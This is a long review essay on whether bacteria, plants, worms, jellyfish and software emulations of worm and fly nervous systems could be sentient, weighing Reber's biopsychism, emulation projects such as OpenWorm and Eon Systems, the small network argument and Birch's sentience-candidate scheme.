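At first the cell tumbles half as often. Five seconds later it is almost back to its usual rate of one tumble a second, although there is still twice as much food. The response is the same whether the concentration rises from 1 unit to 2 or from 100 to 200. Real *E. coli* also respond to proportional changes in some attractants over a wide range of concentrations, much as human senses do.

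Krembel and colleagues tested what the methyl groups contribute by altering the four sites where one kind of receptor can carry them. They made all 16 combinations of working and disabled sites. Cells with four working sites responded to the attractant over a nearly ten-thousand-fold range of concentrations, and their colonies spread about twice as far towards it as away from it. Each disabled site reduced the range about tenfold on average. Colonies with no working sites spread equally in both directions. The alterations also made the receptors more active, so the altered cells differed from normal ones in more than their memory.

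Under a microscope, *E. coli* seems to seek food, avoid danger and remember where it has been. When it meets an attractant and a repellent at once, both chemicals act on the enzyme CheA, and their combined effect produces what looks like a choice. Some details are still unsettled, and in 2010 *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* described the molecular mechanism and timing of adaptation as poorly understood. But assuming that the cell feels something would not help biologists work out how quickly its enzymes act.

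### "All, but only, living organisms"

Reber calls the theory that every cell is conscious the cellular basis of consciousness (CBC), and first proposed a version of it in the 1990s. By 2016 it covered any creature with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to its surroundings and the ability to move. Reber has since extended it with the plant biologist František Baluška, William Miller and others. In *All living organisms are sentient* (2022), Reber, Baluška and Miller attribute experiences that feel good or bad to everything alive, from bacteria to people. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller and colleagues add that nothing else has such experiences. The view that all living things and only living things are conscious is called biopsychism. It differs from panpsychism, which holds that even basic matter has some form of experience.

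Not everyone who links life with sentience concludes that bacteria feel. *Living and Experiencing Response to Commentaries*, which rejects biopsychism, mentions that the Abhidharma, a Buddhist school, also held that only sentient beings are alive. Because the school regarded plants as insentient, it concluded that they are not alive.

Reber and colleagues think a conscious system needs a boundary formed by a cell membrane, a way for the whole cell to take in and assess information, and a memory it can use. In an earlier paper, *Sentience and Consciousness in Single Cells* (2019), Baluška and Reber suggested that excitable membranes, flexible proteins and the vibrating fibres of the cell's internal skeleton are important for consciousness. Neither list explains why any of these things should produce a feeling.

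The three requirements also do not clearly exclude machines. Reber and colleagues criticise integrated information theory because they say it would make a camera conscious once it was built into a vehicle with the sensors of a self-driving car. But a self-driving car has a boundary, a computer that assesses information from its sensors, and a memory. Little except the lack of a cell membrane keeps it from meeting their requirements, and they give no reason why experience should depend on one.

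Reber and colleagues have a reasonable complaint, which Andrews shares, that most researchers take humans as their starting point. They observe that specialists in insects, birds and octopuses have each found consciousness in the animals they study. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, accept part of this criticism but reply that humans have to be the reference point because they are the one case everyone agrees on. Researchers can reduce the bias by looking for signs of simple experiences, such as seeing a colour, instead of distinctively human abilities such as abstract thought.

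### The unexplained leap

Reber and colleagues' main philosophical argument is what they call the emergentist's dilemma. It goes roughly like this:

1. At least some living things have experiences.
2. If the first organisms had none, then experience must have appeared at some later point in evolution, in descendants of organisms that had none.
3. Nobody has explained what biological change could have made this happen. If birds were the first conscious animals, for example, what did their neurons do that their ancestors' neurons did not?
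4. It is therefore more reasonable to think that experience has been there since life began.

The third step is right that people who believe consciousness requires a nervous system cannot yet say why neurons should produce it when other cells do not. But the conclusion raises the same problem at the beginning of life. If the first cells had experiences and the chemicals that formed them did not, that difference also needs explaining. Reber and colleagues admit that they face a dilemma of their own and hope that research on the origin of life will help resolve it. Such research might explain how chemicals came to form a membrane and copy themselves, but this would not explain why the resulting cell felt anything.

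Reber and colleagues hold that only living things are conscious, so they have to explain how consciousness arose from nonconscious matter. A panpsychist could avoid this problem by saying that matter always had some experience.

They also say that later innovations such as flight had precursors in ancient microbes, but those microbes could not fly. In the same way, bacteria might have had the precursors of consciousness, such as receptors and electrical signals, without having any experiences. Whether consciousness had to appear suddenly depends on whether it can have borderline cases.

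### The evidence from behaviour

Reber and colleagues also argue from the abilities of bacteria, which they say include associative learning, stable memories, decision-making, cooperation and even a primitive form of altruism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described such abilities as "competence without comprehension". Reber and colleagues find that description implausible, because each ability would have had to evolve separately.

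Separate abilities often evolve separately, though, and bacteria can evolve quickly. Woodruff (2016), in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*, cites an experiment in which researchers genetically altered bacteria so they could not make flagella. When food was scarce, the bacteria evolved flagella again. They did so by rewiring an existing control system rather than starting from scratch, but mutation and natural selection still restored a complicated ability without the bacteria needing to understand it.

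The evidence for the abilities themselves is also weaker than Reber and colleagues suggest. They have written that bacteria would fit the eight criteria for sentience well if one deleted the references to nervous systems and replaced "animal" with "organism". In a 2021 review, Birch found that the only data they cited on avoidance learning in single cells were Jennings's observations of *Stentor*, which is not a bacterium and may not have learned anything. Their only source on decision-making was a magazine article about random differences in gene activity in *E. coli*. Its author joked that the bacteria have free will, and Reber and Baluška cited this as evidence that bacteria do have it.

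Robinson and colleagues know of no convincing evidence that bacteria can learn associations. The best-known apparent example is that *E. coli* prepares for a lack of oxygen when it gets warmer, which is useful because an animal's gut is both warm and low in oxygen. Robinson and colleagues attribute this response to natural selection, which favoured mutations that happened to link the two. Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, call it a memory stored over generations. That is a reasonable metaphor, but no individual bacterium has to learn anything. To show learning, an experimenter would have to repeatedly pair warmth with plenty of oxygen and find that the same cells changed their response before mutation and selection had time to act. An unpaired control group should not change in the same way.

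Reber and colleagues claim that the cells in a body can work together only if each cell knows that it knows things and that other cells know things too. Robinson and colleagues point out that experiments have found evidence of such insight into other minds only in humans, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. Bacteria can coordinate without this insight. Many release signal molecules that build up only when many cells are nearby, and the cells switch to group behaviour when the concentration is high enough.

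The cholera bacterium makes the switch only when it detects two different signals at once. Nesin and Chandrankunnel, who defend Reber's theory, compare this with the brain, where pathways also meet and branch, and argue that the resulting flexibility may indicate conscious decisions. The example does count against treating each sensory pathway in a bacterium as completely separate. But a simple mechanism can also require two inputs, as a door with two locks does, and pathways in the human brain meet and branch in unconscious processing too.

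Reber and colleagues include plants in their theory and ask why a wounded plant would make anaesthetics if it felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that these substances protect the plant from animals. Morphine, for example, can sedate an animal that bites into a poppy. Plants keep such chemicals away from their living cells and release them only when cells break. Plants also lack the targets through which the drugs relieve pain in animals.

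### Brains and the cells in them

The neuroscientist Brian Key, one of Zalucki's co-authors on the worm, disagrees with Reber. In *Cellular basis of consciousness* (2016), he argues that consciousness belongs to centralised nervous systems, not individual cells, and that Reber's theory does little to explain or predict experience.

In people, damage to certain brain regions can remove consciousness, and electrical stimulation of the brain can produce sensations. In a coma, most of a person's cells are alive, yet the person may experience nothing. So living cells are not enough for the kind of consciousness a person has, even if each cell has some experience of its own. Reber and colleagues say that a human mind is an aggregation of cellular minds, but they would need to explain why the aggregation fails in a coma when most of the cells are still alive.

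Robinson and colleagues mention the further objection that the brain could not carry out reflexes and other unconscious processes if each of its neurons were conscious. This does not follow, because a neuron in a reflex might have an experience that the person doesn't share. But neither the person nor anyone else could ever find out about that experience. Reber and colleagues accept that consciousness is private and unsuited to outside measurement, which makes it hard to see what could count as evidence for their theory.

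### Does a complete mechanism rule out feeling?

Woodruff objects that sentience would have no function in a bacterium. Reber holds that sentience is real and that biology can explain it. If it has effects, Woodruff reasons, it must have some function in bacteria and should show up in the mechanism of chemotaxis. But biologists know which genes produce the receptors, signalling proteins and motors, and these seem to explain the behaviour completely. By Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more than it needs, one should leave sentience out.

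Woodruff's argument applies to every animal with a nervous system, as did Zalucki and colleagues' similar question about the worm. Suppose neuroscientists traced every signal in an injured rat that chose to drink water containing a painkiller. They would find neurons affecting other neurons and muscles, and pain would not appear as an extra step. By Woodruff's reasoning, the rat would feel nothing, and neither would a person whose brain they mapped in the same detail.

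Nesin and Chandrankunnel make a similar point about choice. Robinson and colleagues deny that a bacterium chooses, because its current state determines what it does and because random differences in protein levels explain why cells behave differently. But human behaviour also depends on the state of the brain, and molecules vary randomly between neurons too. If these facts rule out choice in bacteria, they seem to rule it out in people.

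If Woodruff means that a complete mechanistic explanation rules out feeling, the argument would also rule out pain in rats. On a materialist view, a rat's pain is part of the mechanism, much as the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. A physicist who has described how every molecule moves doesn't need to add heat as a further cause, but the gas is still hot. Reber could likewise argue that feeling in *E. coli* is part of its mechanism.

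A narrower version of the objection still holds. Once we know that a set of proteins makes *E. coli* swim towards sugar, we should expect the bacterium to swim that way whether or not this mechanism feels anything. The swimming is then no further evidence of feeling, and we have to ask instead whether a mechanism like this one is likely to feel.

To start investigating whether rats feel pain, researchers can link people's reports of what they feel to activity in the brain, then look for similar activity in rats. A complete map of the rat's brain would make this comparison easier and might strengthen the case that rats feel pain. In *E. coli*, researchers making the same comparison find a few proteins that raise and lower the rate of tumbling. Under most theories of consciousness, nothing about these proteins suggests experience. Integrated information theory might be an exception, because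 the methyl groups form a feedback loop, but Reber and colleagues reject that theory.

Birch discounted the worm's trade-offs partly because their mechanism seemed so direct. That argument is stronger for bacterial chemotaxis than for the worm, but it still relies on theories based mainly on humans. Bacteria might have a form of experience that depends on something different, but then neither their behaviour nor their resemblance to us would give any reason to believe in it.

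Woodruff also argues that if sentience had passed from bacteria to animals, the relevant genes should have survived, like the *Hox* genes, which help to lay out the bodies of both flies and humans. The genes for chemotaxis are not shared so widely. This argument is weaker, because Reber need not tie sentience to those particular genes. Nesin and Chandrankunnel note that several types of ion channel in animals have bacterial origins, and that part of one kind of glutamate receptor is related to a bacterial protein. But sharing parts with animals doesn't show that bacteria or *Stentor* share their feelings.

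Birch considers biopsychism a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis, and objects only when its proponents present it as well supported by evidence. The philosopher Evan Thompson has similarly criticised the idea that being alive implies some awareness. Every living cell responds to some things as attractive and others as harmful, but it doesn't follow that any of these things feel good or bad to the cell. Birch therefore classes single-celled organisms as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities.

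Birch thinks a vet should give antibiotics to an infected dog however many bacteria the drug kills, because the dog is sentient and the bacteria are not. If Reber and colleagues were right, the bacteria would be sentient too, and the vet would need some other reason to ignore how many of them the drug kills.

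## A worm's nervous system in software, and other very small artificial agents

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Several groups have since tried to simulate the worm's nervous system in software. A complete copy would behave like a worm without being alive. To judge whether it feels, one would have to decide whether experience depends on what a nervous system does or on the living matter it is made of.

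### OpenWorm and the Lego robot

Groups in Oregon and Tokyo planned complete models of the worm in the late 1990s but never finished them, according to OpenWorm's history of the field. In about 2004 a team in Hiroshima simulated a worm that backed away from a poke on the head. Nobody had measured how strongly the worm's neurons affect one another, so the team used machine learning to find connection strengths that gave the right behaviour.

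OpenWorm began as a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. Early in 2011 he, the neuroscientist Stephen Larson and others launched the project, which relies on volunteers. *The OpenWorm Project* sets out two goals. The virtual worm should behave so much like a real one that statistical tests cannot distinguish recordings of the two, and it should faithfully model the worm's biology.

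In 2014 the project put an early version of the nervous system into a Lego robot. *Against Complacency*, a chapter of Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, describes how it worked. When the robot's sonar detected a nearby object, it activated artificial versions of the worm's touch neurons. The artificial motor neurons drove electric motors instead of muscles. Nobody had programmed any particular behaviour, but the robot stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved forwards when its food sensor was active. But a wheeled robot can do little except go forwards, back up, turn or stop, so its rough resemblance to a worm is weak evidence that the program worked like a worm's nervous system.

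The project is still unfinished. In a roadmap from February, OpenWorm (2026) describes a working model with a soft simulated body and 95 muscles, driven by 302 identical neurons. The body sends no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm cannot react to touch. The standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, in which a real worm crawling on food would move less than two thousandths of a millimetre. OpenWorm reports that the simulated movement is within 15 per cent of a real worm's on measures such as speed and curvature, but a run this short hardly counts as behaviour. The next steps are to give the model 128 different types of neuron and to make it reverse when tapped, which OpenWorm scheduled for December 2026.

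### What the wiring map leaves out

Birch attributes the slow progress partly to a lack of money and partly to the limits of the connectome, which maps the connections between neurons but not how strongly one neuron affects another. These strengths can greatly change behaviour even in a tiny circuit. In the earlier calculation for a worm at a barrier, the threat had a weight of 0.75 and the food odour 0.4, and a fed worm facing a threat of 0.6 and an odour of 0.8 had a 21 per cent chance of crossing. Swapping the two weights would raise that chance to 97 per cent without changing the wiring.

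The connectome also doesn't show how experience changes these strengths, so a program built from it alone cannot learn as a worm does. It doesn't show what happens inside a neuron either. For example, a worm steers towards a smell by sweeping its head from side to side, and much of this steering depends on a single interneuron. One part of the neuron's long fibre, or axon, tracks where the head is, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A program that gives each neuron only one level of activity could not keep the two signals separate. Birch concludes that a full emulation would have to reproduce what goes on within neurons as well as between them.

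Chemicals that drift between cells, such as the tyramine that makes well-fed worms cautious, are also missing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effect on other neurons, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy.

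Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up.

Nobody has emulated a worm by this standard. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm's work, comes closer than most. It includes 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and its simulated body sends signals back to them. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a worm does. But its builders could check only five neurons against electrical recordings, and they adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Different sets of strengths can produce similar activity,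 so the mechanism behind the model's zigzagging may differ from the worm's. The main obstacle is a shortage of measurements, since an ordinary computer has enough power to simulate a worm.

### Virtual flies

Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms, but researchers know a great deal about what particular neurons do. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced a system that The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes as a complete fly brain connected to a virtual body. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks to food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats.

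Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons. The company uses only a few of the model's outputs, which direct the body much as a steering wheel and pedals direct a car. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual system hardly affects what the fly does, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

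In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, which suggests that walking alone does little to show that a simulation reproduces a fly's brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body using the company Eon's method. Philip Shiu of Eon accepts that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly.

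A later experiment avoided this problem by using an untrained network. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, using settings from an earlier brain model. They put the network in a virtual body and let it look for 32 sources of odour behind walls. For comparison, they shuffled the connections while keeping the number and type of connections each neuron had. They also disabled the mushroom body, a region that insects use to learn about smells.

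| Controller | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Fly's own wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The comparison with the shuffled network, which Eon's video lacked, shows that the fly's particular wiring matters. But the researchers wrote the rules that turned neural activity into steps and turns, so the wiring accounts for only part of the behavior.

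The model also shows what a connectome lacks. In the simulation, a smell activated 68 per cent of the neurons that encode odours in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The researchers could make the simulated fly avoid a smell it had approached by weakening some of the mushroom body's output connections, but this counted as learning about that particular smell only after they cut the strength of one class of connections to 15 per cent. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.

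### Would a copy feel anything?

Birch thinks that a complete emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a sentience candidate, because on present evidence the worm itself is not one. He considers insects, zebrafish and mice candidates, so an emulation of one of them would also be a candidate, provided it showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the original a candidate. Birch admits that feeling might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, which an emulation could leave out. But he considers it a realistic possibility that copying everything behind the behaviour would also copy the feeling, and he thinks people should take precautions against that risk. Emulated animals could replace laboratory animals, but if they felt pain, researchers might cause far more suffering by experimenting on them without limit.

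Birch also argues that we should take evidence from an emulation at face value. A chatbot can reproduce the signs of feeling that people find convincing because it has learned from human writing, but a neuron-by-neuron copy of an insect has not. His argument holds for a copy that nobody has trained to act like the animal. But if researchers train a model to imitate an injured fly, the model's limp is evidence about its training, as the fly with a worm's brain shows.

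None of the virtual flies comes close to meeting Birch's condition. The "dust" that makes Eon's fly clean itself is a signal that the researchers send to neurons already known to trigger grooming, so the cleaning shouldn't be mistaken for tending an injury. A more informative test would give an untrained model the bumblebees' choice between a hot feeder with sweet food and a cool one with less sweet food. If the model weighed remembered heat against remembered sugar, and nobody had built that in, its behavior would match one of the better pieces of evidence for feeling in insects.

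Birch's argument relies on computational functionalism, the view that experience depends on what the parts of a system do and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. Birch treats this as a realistic possibility, not an established fact. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects it. According to *Thoughts On AI Consciousness* (2025), he holds that computation alone is not enough and that awareness depends on our nature as living things. Reber and colleagues go further, holding that every living worm feels but a perfect software copy of one would feel nothing.

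No test of behaviour could settle whether a perfect software copy of a worm's nervous system feels anything, because the copy would behave the same way in either case. The dispute is about what kind of process feeling is. A program that simulates a calculator really does calculate, and if feeling is like calculation, the copy feels whenever the worm does. But if feeling is like digestion, the copy lacks it, since a program that simulates digestion doesn't digest any food.

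Evidence that feeling is connected with life does not automatically favour the first answer. Even if feelings evolved to help bodies stay alive, for example, a program might still have them. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* proposes sorting such evidence by whether it bears on a "biological requirement", a link between consciousness and biology close enough to determine whether artificial systems could be conscious.

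### Agents that start small

Birch describes a 2020 experiment by Bernard and colleagues in which simulated robots, not copied from any animal, evolved ways to coordinate with one another in a game. Each robot had a network of 410 artificial neurons, over a hundred more than *C. elegans* has. But the connections changed only from one generation to the next, so no robot could learn during its lifetime. *C. elegans* can learn, as can *Stentor*, which has no neurons. Birch considers the robots much simpler than *C. elegans* in important respects.

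Birch would count a more complex population of virtual agents as sentience candidates if they had about as many neurons as a fly and evolved to tend their injuries, avoid places where they had been hurt and trade risk against reward. They would never have encountered an insect, so they could not be imitating one, but the other explanations that apply to animals would still be possible. For example, evolution could give a virtual agent a fixed rule for trade-offs, as it seems to have done for parasitic wasps. Researchers could at least look for such a rule by inspecting every connection in the agent.

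Some theories of consciousness suggest that an agent could be far simpler than this and still have experiences. One is Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory. Activity in the brain's sensory areas may reflect the outside world, come from imagination or be noise. On Lau's theory, a perception is conscious when a second process classifies this activity as a reliable sign of how the world is now. Programmers have already built similar systems, in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Lau accepts that the theory "predicts that very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious".

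Lau also requires that the monitoring process belong to a rational agent with beliefs, desires and plans, and that its outputs inform the agent's planning. A program that only sorts images would fail this requirement. How much else the requirement excludes depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to predict what it does, and a fairly simple robot might qualify by that standard. Even then, the robot would not be sentient in Birch's sense unless its experiences felt good or bad. Birch suggests that this would take a second monitor, which checks the system's evaluations instead of its perceptions, and he sees no great difficulty in building one.

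### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, use such cases against theories of consciousness in general. The argument has three steps:

1. A theory proposes that some feature of the brain is enough for consciousness.
2. A network of a few neurons can have that feature.
3. The small network is not conscious, so the feature is not enough.

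The simplest example is a pair of neurons, A and B, that excite each other. Some researchers think a perception becomes conscious through recurrent processing, in which later stages of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, and two neurons are enough for this kind of loop. Suppose a flash of light excites A, and a signal takes 10 milliseconds to pass between the neurons and keeps 95 per cent of its strength each time. Without a connection from B back to A, the activity would stop at B after 10 milliseconds. With one, the signal will have passed between them 30 times after 300 milliseconds and will still have about 21 per cent of its original strength (0.95^30). Many researchers think a stimulus takes roughly 300 milliseconds to become conscious in people, so if recurrence is enough for consciousness, these two neurons would be conscious of the flash.

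Other theories require slightly larger networks. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony, and seven can compete and settle into the stable "resonant" states that some theories require. A thermostat has the loop between sensing and acting that other theories emphasise.

Herzog and colleagues argue that adding a requirement to a theory of consciousness does little to exclude very small systems. A few more neurons can provide a simple form of attention. A pocket calculator finds square roots better than most people, presumably without being conscious. Size alone doesn't seem to matter, because a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, is no more plausible a candidate for consciousness than a line of three. Even nine neurons in three loosely linked groups can score highly on Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman's measure of complexity.

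One reply is to accept the conclusion of the theory and reject the third step. Crosby points out in *Why Artificial Consciousness Matters?* that integrated information theory does this, since it implies that a small set of connected logic gates is conscious. Herzog and colleagues object that it is then unclear what happens when two small conscious networks are joined. There might be one subject, two, or a new one for every loop. The four rhopalia of a box jellyfish raise the same problem, so anyone who attributes experience to parts of a nervous system faces it, but it doesn't show that small networks feel nothing.

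A second reply is that the theories give only part of what consciousness requires. Recurrence might make the difference between conscious and unconscious vision in a human brain that already has everything else it needs, just as a switch makes the difference between a lit lamp and a dark one only if the lamp has a bulb and power. Herzog and colleagues largely agree, and suspect that many of the proposed features are necessary but not sufficient. The theories could then still be right about human brains, but they would be much less useful for simple organisms. Finding a necessary feature in a worm or a jellyfish wouldn't show that the animal is conscious, although its absence would show that it isn't.

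Crosby turns the argument into a method called the "Roomba test", after the robot vacuum cleaner, which moves by itself and represents its surroundings in a rudimentary way. Anyone whose theory does not tie consciousness to a particular material should describe, and preferably build, the simplest machine that would meet the theory's criteria for consciousness. They can then accept that the machine is conscious or use the example to improve the theory. If no such machine is possible, the theory is less general than it seemed.

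Birch and other researchers found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal global workspace, a system that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Some theorists identify such a system with consciousness. A program that implements one could be very simple. Birch finds it hard to believe that such a program would be a sentience candidate, and says this might count against computational functionalism. It might also mean only that present theories are immature.

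The whole argument depends on confidence in its third step, and that confidence comes from intuition. The intuition is strong for two neurons or a thermostat, but some animals' nervous systems are nearly as small. Zanichelli and colleagues mention *Intoshia variabili*, a parasite with as few as four to six neurons, fewer than some of the networks Herzog and colleagues describe. Someone who is sure that this parasite feels nothing, but unsure about *C. elegans*, needs to explain what the other 296 or so neurons might add beyond a higher count.

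## How far the evidence supports a judgment

These organisms differ in more than their number of neurons. The table compares the living organisms and leaves out the software models, because nobody has yet built a complete copy of a worm's nervous system.

| | Neurons | Central integration | Nociception | Best evidence of learning | Trade-offs | Quality of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
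| *C. elegans* | 302 | Nerve ring in the head | Yes, in known neurons | Avoids smells and bacteria that harmed it | Hungry worms cross barriers more readily | Good, with several laboratories finding the trade-off |
| Box jellyfish | About 4,000 in the rhopalia | Four linked clusters, no known centre | Unknown | Avoids stripes after bumping into them | Unknown | One team, few animals |
| Starlet sea anemone | A nerve net | None known | Pulls back from shocks | Links a light with a shock | Unknown | The same team found the effect twice |
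| Plants | None | None known | Wound signals, no nociceptors | *Mimosa* ignores harmless jolts | *Mimosa* risks its leaves more in dim light | Good for habituation, poor for association |
| *Stentor* and *Paramecium* | None | Within one cell | Avoid harm, no nociceptors | *Stentor* ignores harmless taps | None shown | Good for habituation, mixed for association |
| *E. coli* | None | Within one cell | Avoids harmful chemicals, no nociceptors | A memory of a few seconds | Attractants and repellents act on one enzyme | Excellent for swimming, no good evidence of association |

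The worm has the strongest case overall, and among the organisms without a brain, the sea anemone has the best-controlled evidence of associative learning. But the gaps in the table make the comparison less fair than it looks. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, met the same problem in 2019 when it searched the scientific literature for 53 possible signs of consciousness in 18 groups of organisms. The less researchers had studied a group, the fewer signs it seemed to have, with a correlation of −0.86. This is partly because a sign that nobody has looked for cannot count as present. In later work on a wider set of traits, the organisation noted that there is rarely evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least-known traits concern emotion.

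### Where each theory puts the lower limit

Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these differences matter. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker traces feeling to the midbrain and the basal ganglia, which lie beneath the cortex. In Merker's view, these regions simulate the animal's body as it moves through space. They combine information from several senses with copies of the brain's commands to the muscles and signals about the body's needs. They also give each need a value, which helps the animal decide what to do next. Barron and Klein argue that a region called the central complex does a similar job in insects.

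On a theory of this type, a particular kind of central integration matters most, and habituation hardly matters. The worm's nerve ring combines signals, but Rethink Priorities concluded that the worm seems to lack a region that handles space and movement as a vertebrate's midbrain does. The theory's lower limit for sentience therefore lies somewhere around insects, and the worm falls below it unless someone finds such a region.

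Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of selected information in the brain, for which the usual evidence is attention and working memory. For example, honeybees in a maze with many arms avoid returning to arms they have already searched. Nobody has shown anything like this in the organisms in the table, so on a strict reading of the theory, the threshold for consciousness again lies well above them.

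If a workspace is defined loosely, the limit could fall as low as bacteria. Tomasik (2017), in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms*, compares the brain's broadcasts with sigma factors, proteins that switch on sets of bacterial genes. In *Bacillus subtilis*, one sigma factor activates more than 200 genes in response to heat, acid, salt or starvation. But a definition that includes sigma factors would also include a fire alarm that unlocks doors and stops lifts. A workspace is supposed to let many processes use the same information flexibly, whereas a sigma factor triggers a largely fixed set of genes.

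Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory counts learning as evidence of consciousness only if it is unlimited associative learning, which none of these organisms has shown. But they don't take its absence to mean that an organism is unconscious, so the theory doesn't set a lower limit on which organisms could be conscious.

Integrated information theory sets the lowest threshold for consciousness. It requires little more than feedback, so the worm and the nerve nets would probably qualify, and *E. coli* might too. But the theory doesn't measure whether consciousness feels good or bad, so it sets no threshold for sentience.

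Biopsychism sets the limit of sentience at the living cell. On this view, the differences in the table don't affect whether an organism feels, though they might affect what it feels.

### Birch's five realistic possibilities

Governments can't wait for one of these theories to win. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch therefore looks for a *meta-consensus*, an idea from political theory. People who disagree about which position is right may still agree about which positions deserve to be taken seriously. Birch proposes five, from the narrowest to the broadest:

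- R1: Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have, such as those in the granular prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.
- R2: Sentience requires the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, so only mammals have it.
- R3: Mammals need a neocortex to be sentient, but in other animals a different structure can do the same job, such as the pallium in birds.
- R4: Even mammals don't need a neocortex. Deeper structures, above all the midbrain, can produce at least a minimal form of sentience, but only in vertebrates.
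- R5: As in R4, the midbrain and connected structures are enough. Structures that do a similar job in other animals, such as the central complex in insects, are enough too.

Global workspace theory fits R3 best. Merker's theory is compatible with R4 or R5, and Birch places Barron, Klein, Ginsburg and Jablonka in R5.

Birch claims only that nobody should base policy on a view outside this range at present, not that every such view is certainly false. The view that sentience requires language is too narrow, because people who lose language after a brain injury and later recover it can often describe what they experienced in the meantime. The view that a spinal cord alone is enough for sentience is too broad. So is biopsychism, although Birch thinks biopsychists could accept the scheme if they admitted that their view is speculative for now.

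Within this range, Birch sorts organisms and other systems by two definitions. A *sentience candidate* must meet two conditions:

1. The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the system.
2. There is enough evidence to identify what might harm its welfare and to design and assess precautions.

A sentience candidate doesn't have to be likely to feel, but it isn't enough that nobody can rule sentience out, because science can't yet do that conclusively for anything. Birch admits that the first condition involves a value judgment, since it depends on what would be irresponsible to ignore.

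An *investigation priority* falls short of candidacy, but also has to meet two conditions:

1. Further research could plausibly make it a candidate.
2. Human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

Anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk should consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch wants citizens' panels to help decide this after hearing the evidence, and they might reasonably decide to do nothing. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for instance, there might be no sensible way to help them. For investigation priorities, the main task is to learn more. Birch thinks companies that want to farm insect larvae should support the research needed to judge whether the larvae are candidates.

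Birch's Proposal 18 applies these definitions to invertebrates. The candidates are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters and their close relatives; and adult insects. The investigation priorities are nematodes, spiders, insect larvae, snails and slugs, and one suborder of shrimps. Plants and single-celled organisms are in neither group.

The proposal doesn't mention cnidarians. The experiments on box jellyfish and sea anemones appeared only a year before the book. The case for making box jellyfish an investigation priority now seems about as strong as the case for nematodes. Box jellyfish learn, their rhopalia combine information before the muscles act, and people catch some jellyfish for food and keep others in aquariums. The case for anemones is weaker on R5, because nobody has found anything in their nerve nets that might work like a midbrain.

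### Does the scheme exclude simple organisms on evidence?

Good evidence supports some of the limits that Birch sets. People born without the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. This is strong evidence that human experience doesn't depend on the cerebellum, even though it has about 69 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the cortex.

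This kind of evidence shows which parts of the brain a person needs in order to feel, but not what an organism without such a brain needs. The evidence against feeling in the spinal cord is also indirect. After some spinal injuries, people feel nothing below the injury, which shows that the cord gives them no feeling there. But if the severed cord had some experience of its own, they would have no way of knowing. Courts rightly ignore this possibility when doctors declare a patient brain-dead, because there is no evidence for it, though nobody has shown it to be false.

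Plants and single cells are in a similar position. R5 extends sentience to other animals only as far as they have something resembling a vertebrate midbrain, so it excludes simple organisms largely because the evidence behind it comes from vertebrates. Andrews's complaint about theories based on humans applies to R5 almost unchanged. R5 also assumes that only the general type of processing matters, not the details. Someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be, and Birch concedes that different panels of experts could reach different views even about insects. He counts all adult insects as candidates because they all have a central complex, although most of the behavioural evidence comes from bees and fruit flies.

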